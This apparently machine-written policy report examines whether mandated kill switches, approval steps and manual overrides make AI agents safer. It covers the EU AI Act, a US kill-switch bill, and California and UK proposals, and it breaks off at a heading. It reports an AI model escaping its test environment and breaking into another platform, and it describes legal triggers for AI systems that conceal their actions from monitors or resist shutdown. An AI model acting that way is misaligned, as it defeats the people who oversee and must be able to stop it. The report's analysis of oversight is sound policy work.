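# Do mandated override mechanisms make autonomous AI agents safer, or only easier to approve?

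## Kill switches, approval steps, manual controls and assurance

An override is any way for a person to stop, refuse or take over what an automated system is doing. Factory machines, lifts and aircraft have had overrides for decades. Legislators are now writing rules that would require overrides for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. The question is whether these override mandates make harm less likely, or mostly give regulators and buyers a condition to tick off in place of proof that the system is safe.

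Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete an old folder. Before the deletion runs, a box appears with the command and a request for permission. The programmer glances at it and clicks yes. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Recent versions normally start in another mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the actions. Anthropic warns that this mode does not guarantee safety.

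The programmer may have approved the request because they recognised the folder and knew it was disposable, or because the previous thirty requests were all harmless. The session log looks the same in both cases. The second case is usually called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many permission requests, nearly all of them harmless.

### Stopping, consenting, taking over

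The permission box is one of three kinds of override, and they differ in what the person has to do.

A kill switch halts a system or cuts off access to it. Someone has to notice that something is wrong and press it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the person deciding whether to press need not consider the effects, so the designer has to consider them in advance. The stop must not create new hazards, it must hold until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The person has to act between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm, so they must be alert and within reach of the switch. The system must also be safe once it has stopped.

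An emergency stop does not always reduce risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation exempts machines on which it would not, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. For machines that work together, the regulation requires stop controls to also stop any related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. Both points apply to software. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable, and stopping an agent achieves little if the programs it has launched keep running.

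An approval step makes the system wait for a person's consent before it acts. The person has to decide whether the action should go ahead, but can in principle take as long as needed because the system does nothing in the meantime. If the supervisor falls asleep, an agent waiting for approval stays stopped, whereas a machine with a kill switch keeps running. The main weakness is that a supervisor who is in a hurry, and has learned that yes is nearly always the right answer, may approve an action without considering it properly.

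Approval is useful only if the approver can tell a bad action from a good one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say this requires the approver to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's goals, its plan and what it has already done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that later carry it out. But asking for approval of every command becomes infeasible as tasks get longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends matching human checkpoints to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing them only as an agent demonstrates reliability.

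Manual control is the most demanding of these mechanisms for a person, who has to take over the task in whatever state the system has left it. This takes working controls, practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which is slow to build. Bainbridge (1983) notes in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated process plants, that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly acts on very little information. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

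One device can serve two of these purposes. A driver who brakes an automated car usually stops the automation and takes over the driving. The distinction still matters because someone may be able to stop the car but be in no condition to drive it.

### Existence, assignment and effectiveness

Rules that call for "human oversight" can require different things. A rule can require that a control exists, such as a button, a prompt or a steering wheel. It can require assignment, meaning that a named or qualified person has the job of using the control. Or it can require effectiveness, meaning that the person uses the control when danger arises and prevents the harm.

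An inspector can check that an override exists by looking at the product, and that someone is assigned to use it by looking at a staff rota or job description. Checking that it is effective is much harder, because someone has to stage or simulate the danger with the kind of people who will be on duty, under a realistic workload, and count how often they prevent the harm. The result depends on the product, the person and the workplace together, so a manufacturer cannot establish it alone. It can also change after approval if the employer gives each supervisor twice as many systems to watch.

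The programmer's permission box meets the demand that a control exist. It also loosely meets the demand that someone be assigned to it, since the user must answer. But we can't tell from either fact how likely the user would have been to refuse if the folder had held the company's only backup. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer is not the same as having reliable oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and whether the situation recovers, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

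### Assurance and safety credit

Assurance is evidence, which outsiders can check, that a system's risk is acceptably low in its intended use. A rule gives safety credit when it requires less other proof or fewer other safeguards on the assumption that an override will work.

A lift's protection against falling does not depend on the passenger. The annex to the EU's Lifts Directive, *Essential Health and Safety Requirements*, requires at least two independent ropes or chains if the car hangs from them, and an overspeed governor unless the drive itself prevents overspeed. A separate device, independent of the suspension, must prevent free fall and be able to stop the car at its rated load and highest expected speed. The lift must be unable to move unless that device is in working position. Interlocks on the landing doors prevent the car from starting in normal operation until the doors are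 shut and locked. Engineers can check all of this by calculation, testing and inspection, and the results provide the assurance. The annex also requires a two-way link to a rescue service for anyone trapped inside, which must work even if the normal power supply fails.

So the emergency button in such a lift calls for help, and designers don't use fewer ropes because of it. Florida goes further and keeps the stop control away from ordinary passengers. The Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches* permits an openly usable emergency stop in a solid-walled passenger lift only if the lift dates from before May 14, 1979. In new ones, the stop switch must need a key or sit behind a locked cover. Cars with perforated walls must still have an emergency stop, presumably because fingers or clothing can touch the shaft while the car is moving. The rule treats a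 kill switch as useful where it addresses a particular hazard, and as better locked where it doesn't.

Suppose instead that a regulator let the installer leave out the free-fall device because passengers can press stop. That would be safety credit, and the arithmetic shows what it depends on. Take a machine that gets into a dangerous state once in 1,000 days, with a person who fails to prevent the harm in one such case out of ten. The probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function does not work when it is needed, is then 0.1:

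rate of harm = rate of dangerous states × probability of failure on demand = 1/1,000 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 days

A regulator who trusts the 0.1 failure probability can accept a machine that goes wrong ten times as often as would otherwise be tolerable. If the person has stopped paying attention and the true figure is 0.9, harm comes about once in 1,100 days, and the regulator has approved a machine nearly as dangerous as one with no override. Even 0.1 is hard to achieve. The person has to notice the problem, decide and act, and then the mechanism has to respond. If each of those four steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, the override works only about 66% of the time.

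Established industries treat overrides differently. In machinery, an emergency stop may not replace other safeguards. ISO classes it as a complementary measure, and the EU regulation likewise makes it a backup. Nuclear regulators do give credit for manual actions, but the operator must show that the actions qualify. The US standard on manual actions at nuclear plants, as summarized by GlobalSpec, sets time requirements that an action must meet before it can "receive credit in the safety analysis", and helps determine which actions a person may perform and which must be automatic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2014), has issued its own guidance on crediting manual actions. For emergencies involving fire, an NRC technical report calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the steps as far as possible, with enough time to finish before the damage occurs.

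AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined one from Google DeepMind. Among other objections, and building partly on weaknesses DeepMind had already identified, it found that the case relied on human oversight without justification. The case did not adequately specify what the oversight would involve in practice. It also compared AI systems to human employees, which the reviewers found weak because AI systems act faster and at greater scale, many copies can fail in the same way at once, and their output may exceed what people can realistically review. In this report's terms, the case counted an override as a safety measure without showing that it worked. The review does not support removing human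 oversight, since it objects equally to relying on tests of the product alone, which it says are never treated as sufficient in aviation, nuclear power or medical devices.

### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Research on earlier kinds of automation gives a general reason to doubt a human override that hasn't been tested. Automation complacency is the drop in attention that sets in when a machine is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that it occurs when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The review found much the same for automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid failed to flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Training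 and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second approver may not solve the problem.

People can stop watching a machine without being lazy. If it errs once in a thousand times and they have other work waiting, they turn to that work, and on 999 of those occasions that is a sensible choice.

Bainbridge had described a deeper problem in 1983. Automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over in an emergency. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, particularly the fine timing of control actions, so a veteran who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades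 too, since people easily retrieve only what they use often. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable, which is close to the programmer's position in front of the permission box.

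The paper suggests giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, training them on simulators, using automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and designing machines to fail obviously. These measures cost money, and the most successful automation may require the most spending on operator training because it rarely needs a human to step in. A mandate that requires only a control doesn't account for these costs.

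Bainbridge did not measure any of this directly and presented the remedies as suggestions for discussion, so the argument gives a reason to test human overrides but doesn't show how often they fail. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and also worry that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to approve without much scrutiny. They argue for this mechanism but do not demonstrate it.

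The argument also applies unevenly to the three kinds of override. Loss of skill is a serious problem for manual control but hardly matters for a kill switch, which anyone should be able to press without thinking. The difficulty of keeping watch does affect a kill switch. An approval step removes the need to watch, since a prompt alerts the person, but the person still has to judge decisions made by something faster and perhaps better informed.

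### Three views and five questions

One view is that required overrides reduce risk because they give people a chance to catch failures that nobody foresaw. Another is that they mainly help systems get approved, by reassuring regulators and buyers and leaving someone to blame, whether or not they prevent much harm. A third is that an override should get credit for safety only to the extent that trials show people using it to prevent harm.

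Five questions divide these views, and each has a field where the evidence is best:

- Can a person who has been supervising a machine take over in time, as automated cars require of their drivers?
- Does counting on a person to step in lower the proof that regulators demand of the machine, as it might in aircraft certification?
- Does halting a system prevent harm, or merely postpone or move it, a question that financial markets have faced with their trading halts?
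- Do people refuse the dangerous action when an AI agent asks for permission?
- Can a stop order reach a running AI agent, along with everything it has set in motion?

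## What AI laws and bills require of an override

A law can require only that an override exist. A stricter law requires the company to demonstrate the control, either in front of an inspector or in a drill. The strictest requires a stated level of performance, for instance that a stop order halt 99% of running agents within a minute. Only a performance level gives a regulator a figure for the probability of failure on demand. A demonstration is weaker evidence, because a control that fails half the time will pass half its drills.

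The EU's AI Act requires override controls, as would a bill in the US Congress. A plan for California and an amendment that the British government opposes would also require demonstrations of such controls. Neither the act nor the bill sets a performance level for the controls, and neither do the Californian and British proposals as their backers describe them.

### What an overseer must be able to do under the EU's AI Act

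The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Oversight is meant to reduce risks "in particular" where they persist despite the act's other requirements. Article 14 therefore adds oversight to the other duties, much as machinery rules require an emergency stop in addition to guards, and does not itself grant safety credit.

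Access to education is one of the areas the act treats as high-risk, so take a university that uses an AI system to rank applicants. The provider must enable the admissions officer who oversees it to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the rankings correctly;
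- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An inspector could check the last two fairly easily by looking for the button and for a way to change a ranking. The others depend on how the officer thinks. A provider might supply a manual with a page on automation bias, and the officer might read it, agree with it and keep accepting the rankings, because instructions do not prevent the bias.

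The provider also has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". That is sensible for a law that covers many kinds of product, but it leaves room for the provider to argue about how much is enough. "Effectively" is the most demanding word in the article, but the article gives no way to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough. It adds that compliance tests are likely to be complex too. The act requires a conformity assessment, a check against its requirements before a high-risk system goes on sale. But without an agreed measure, an assessor can more easily confirm that the provider has thought about oversight than that the oversight works.

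The only number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker misses one false match in ten, both will miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they are fooled by the same lookalikes. The article does not set how many errors the checkers must catch. It also lets EU or national law waive the second checker in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

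Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, a date that worried businesses because too few standards and technical guidelines were ready, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

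Even then, many agents may fall outside the rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. An ordinary coding agent probably meets neither condition, even if it deletes a valuable folder.

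Gardhouse and colleagues also find the oversight rules a poor fit for systems meant to run largely without people. They describe an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that ran a small vending business. In Anthropic's office it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. They stress that the failures in the first trial were a pattern across the whole run, not a single wrong output. A stop button helps with such failures only if someone is tracking the losses and decides to stop the agent.

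### The power to withdraw a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build agents and other products. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission also already has something like a kill switch, though the provider has to operate it. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

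These powers are a last resort. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. If a provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

The AI Office can gather its own evidence about a model. But Article 93 does not require the provider to show beforehand that it could carry out a recall, how long that would take, or what would happen to agents in the middle of a task.

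### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is closer to a pure override mandate. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for the bill. The first is that an OpenAI model escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second is that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, which the sponsors considered awkward.

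The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A company that never offers its system to outsiders would not be covered, however powerful the system. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

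Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing outputs;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

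The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, starting with steps short of a full shutdown. A company might slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement for companies, but in the bill's text, dated ten days before its introduction, throttling is only an option for the department to consider. The difference could matter to a hospital that relies on a model, because a slower or older system might be safer than none. The bill does require the department to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

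The department could order a company to act once it determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. One such incident is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other triggers, which require no damage, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These triggers would let the department step in early, but only if someone detects the incident.

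None of them applies to events within "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is awkward because a test that went wrong partly prompted the bill. The department would presumably argue that the OpenAI model was no longer in structured testing once it left its sandbox.

Suppose a company's agents begin breaking into banks. Under the bill, the company has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, but the department may order a shutdown sooner. If it does, the company must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. After the company confirms the shutdown, the department must verify compliance through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or another forensic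 review.

That is a serious check, but it comes after the switch has either worked or failed. The text requires no test, drill or inspection before an order. The department would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary and due 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to comply with the rule three months before they saw the standards. Interference with a shutdown instruction is itself a trigger, so people might first discover that a switch does not work when they try to use it in an emergency.

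The department could look earlier by subpoenaing documents and testimony or opening investigations. It might also write into its rule that a company cannot "maintain" a capability without testing it. The text leaves that choice to the department, and a later administration could remove the requirement.

The penalties are large for the smaller companies that the bill covers. Most violations would cost up to $2 million a day, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day. Violating the emergency provisions, which include shutdown orders, would cost up to $20 million a day, equal to the daily revenue of a company that takes in $7.3 billion a year. But a company that discovers a technical defect and corrects it within 30 days has committed no violation, even if the defect had left it out of compliance. This may encourage companies to look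 for defects, but it also means that a company could go without a working shutdown mechanism for weeks and owe nothing.

One supporter, Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, expects the switch to help sell AI as well as control it. He compares it to the brakes on a car and predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". In effect, customers would be treating agents as safer because they have a switch. Whether they should depends on how well the switch works, which the bill would not require anyone to measure in advance.

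### California's demonstration

California may require more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, and five days later appointed four experts to advise on the recommendations the order called for. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the proposals under consideration included an emergency shutoff for frontier models (the most advanced ones) and independent verifiers stationed inside the companies that build them. One of the four experts, the former White House official Jason Goldman, said the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down". A company can't establish that just by showing that a shutoff exists, because reliability depends on how well the shutoff works.

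The resulting report came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A CalMatters article, republished as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), says more concretely that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down models in emergencies. The state could use its own power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

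This goes further than the congressional bill because a company would have to demonstrate its override before an emergency. How much further depends on what the demonstration involves. A company could switch off a test copy at a quiet time while an inspector watches. A harder test would be unannounced, take place during normal traffic, and measure how many agents and the programs they had launched were still running a minute later. The panel also recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, which would be a natural place to specify the harder test.

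These are all still recommendations. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". A law could give the state that authority without requiring companies to demonstrate that a shutdown would work, so the demonstration requirement may not be enacted.

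### Britain's refusal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a government minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before resuming work.

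In September 2026 the UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026). It argued that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly objected that a British switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems created in the United States.

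This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to stop an American model. It is weaker against the cases ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had in mind, where attackers use data centres in Britain or a developer builds a dangerous system there. The government also has not rejected human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, sets out guardrails on which Andy Burnham wants international agreement. They include being able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and having independent experts check how developers manage the risks. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion, so it is too early to know whether anyone will have to prove that stepping in works.

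### Evidence without a control

An audit law requires evidence about an AI system or its developer, but need not require an override. In September Newsom signed two laws that prepare for such audits. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The November report would go further by making independent testing compulsory while companies train, develop and deploy their models.

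An auditor can learn something about how well a shutdown works by having the company run it, timing it and looking for processes that survive. Confirming that the company has a written shutdown plan shows only that the plan exists. Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. The panel therefore suggests that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning the evaluations itself.

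An audit cannot halt a runaway agent, however, and a regulator who learns of a danger from an audit still needs a way to act on it. A law could require both a kill switch and a test of it by someone outside the company. The California recommendations come closest to that combination.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Must a control exist? | Must someone demonstrate it? | Is there a performance level? |
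|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Article 14 sets no trial | No; oversight must be effective, without a measure |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law; enforceable since August 2026 | No; the Commission can request withdrawal or recall | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House | Yes, four capabilities | Only after a shutdown order | No; shutdown standards are voluntary |
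| California panel report | Recommendations | Yes | Yes, by developers | None announced |
| UK amendment | Proposal that the government opposes | Yes, in data centres | Yes, through regular exercises | None reported |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | No; they set rules for outside assessors | No |

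## The case that required overrides reduce risk

An override that fails most of the time can still make a system safer, as long as nobody weakens the other safeguards because of it. If AI agents would otherwise cause eight serious accidents a year, and people using overrides prevented two of them, the total would fall to six. By this reasoning, a mandate can be worth having even if it doesn't specify how well overrides must work. The case draws on the AI Kill Switch Act sponsors' arguments, machinery-safety engineering practice, and research into AI systems that accept correction.

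### Failures that tests miss

Testers mostly look for failures they have thought of. A company may discover "some sort of flaw" only after finishing a model, as Representative Ted Lieu said in an August interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The company or the government then needs a way to shut the model down. Lieu compared the "AI Kill Switch" bill to crash testing for cars, but the comparison is loose because manufacturers crash cars before selling them, whereas the bill would act on finished models.

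Stop buttons have an advantage against hazards that nobody foresaw. A designer has to know that a saw blade is dangerous to fit a guard over it, but a worker with a stop button can react to smoke or a colleague's scream without knowing the cause. The European Commission's guide to the EU's 2006 machinery directive describes emergency stops as something for operators to use when a hazard arises despite the other protective measures. Likewise, a supervisor who sees an AI agent emailing strangers can stop it without first knowing why it is doing so.

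Supporters also assume that a separate last layer will catch some of what the earlier ones let through. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial example. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the company's agents. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This layer worked because it was separate from OpenAI, with Hugging Face's own staff and software watching its systems. But a kill switch at OpenAI would have done nothing until someone there realised the agents had escaped.

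Perez also found that nobody stopped the AI system in roughly 80% of 1,213 reported incidents of harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 incidents, from which Perez kept the 1,213. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity in cases involving agents or physical harm, and mostly legal or institutional in cases of informational, economic or societal harm.

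The finding about agents supports a mandate, since a duty to maintain a shutdown capability would directly address that gap. But the finding doesn't show how much harm the capability would prevent. Lists of harmful incidents tend to leave out cases in which someone stopped the system before it did damage, so the 80% figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are. The lack of a stop mechanism also doesn't show that a person would have used one in time.

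### Why companies might not build one

A company pays to build a shutdown mechanism and loses business whenever it uses it, while much of the harm from a runaway agent would fall on people outside the company. A rival that skips the work can release its product sooner, so even a company that wants a good mechanism may put it off. A mandate helps by imposing the same cost on competitors. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety planning cannot rest on voluntary commitments alone.

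Mandated overrides have a precedent in the continuous brakes that, Perez notes, Congress required interstate railroads to fit in 1893. These brakes let the engineer control the train's speed. Because they work through connected cars, a railroad gained less from fitting them when the cars it received from other lines had none. A common rule solved a problem that each railroad would have struggled to solve alone.

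The argument is weaker where customers want the control anyway. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for something like a kill switch in their contracts. Mark Beall predicts that developers with such control will "win customers their competitors can't", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. If Beall is right, many developers will offer this control without a law. Customers mostly bargain for their own protection, however. A bank may insist on being able to turn off its own agent, but its contract does little to protect outsiders the agent might harm.

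The bill also would not hold all developers to the same requirements. Lieu says that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, which people can download, modify and run on their own computers. The developer cannot switch off those copies.

Anthropic could already withdraw its models before any law required it to have that ability. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of them. It could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, a mandate may add little to the developer's ability to cut off all access. It could add more by requiring narrower controls, such as the ability to suspend a single account or block one pattern of use.

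### What a switch costs

The last premise is that an override is cheap compared with a catastrophe. Suppose a shutdown mechanism costs $20 million a year to build, staff and test, and would prevent a quarter of disasters that each cost $10 billion. It pays for itself if the chance of such a disaster is at least 0.8% a year:

$20 million ÷ (0.25 × $10 billion) = 0.008

A needless shutdown can cost much more than the mechanism. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order. It had objected that the weakness behind the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. If a mistaken shutdown costs $500 million and happens once a decade, it adds an average of $50 million a year, and the break-even chance of disaster rises to 2.8%. The premise still holds if disasters are that likely or would cost much more than $10 billion,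 as the bill's supporters fear. But it depends on officials and companies rarely shutting systems down by mistake.

### Multiplying the chances

The quarter in that example comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step:

chance of preventing harm = notices × decides rightly × acts in time × mechanism works × stopping averts the harm

Suppose an agent that issues refunds starts paying the wrong people. Each figure below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The supervisor notices in time to act in half of such cases. The supervisor then decides to stop the agent 80% of the time, and otherwise waits to see whether the payments have an innocent explanation. The supervisor reaches the control before serious losses occur 70% of the time. The control works 99% of the time. Stopping the agent averts the loss 90% of the time; in the other 10%, the bank has already sent the money.

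0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

The probability of failure on demand is therefore about 0.75, even though the switch itself almost never fails. Improving the switch hardly changes the result:

| Change to the example | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| The switch never fails | 25.2% |
| The supervisor always acts in time | 35.6% |
| The supervisor notices nine times in ten | 44.9% |

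If the supervisor noticed only one case in twenty, even a perfect switch would prevent the harm about 2.5% of the time.

Perez describes a death in which a stop mechanism was available but bystanders did not use it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught McCluskey's shirt, which tightened around the throat. Surveillance video shows people passing for more than twenty minutes. Some tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button within reach. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

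By the same arithmetic, a mandate can do the most good at a company that has no way to stop its agents. That company's chance of preventing harm is zero, whatever else it does, and a switch that works 99% of the time raises it to a quarter. If a company's switch already works 90% of the time, the same requirement raises the chance only from about 23% to 25%, and the company would do more good by spending the money on detection.

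### A backup to other safeguards

Machinery engineers have long required emergency stops but have not treated them as enough. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) sets an order of priority in Annex I. The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design, then protect people against the risks that remain, and finally warn users about any that are left. The manufacturer therefore cannot use a warning label instead of a guard just to save money.

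The same annex requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but only as a backup, so a machine with one still needs its guards. The successor law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), keeps this rule in almost identical words. ISO (1996) had included the rule in its standard for emergency stops before either law.

According to the European Commission's guide, an emergency stop can keep a dangerous situation from becoming an accident, or make the accident less severe. It "does not itself provide protection", because a worker's hand can reach a blade before anyone presses the button. The guide also warns that some functions, such as cooling or dust extraction, may have to keep running after the stop. If a faster stop would make a machine tip over or break apart, the ordinary stop control may be better.

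The 2023 regulation extends this approach to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle that moves around a work site. The machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely, stop or start it, or move it to a safe position, and it must be unable to operate when that function is inactive. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders, so the override supplements the machine's own safeguards.

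In their more careful statements, supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act make a similarly limited claim. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch", which makes the switch necessary but not sufficient. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls the bill a step in the right direction and says more work is needed on superintelligent AI. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

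### The off-switch game

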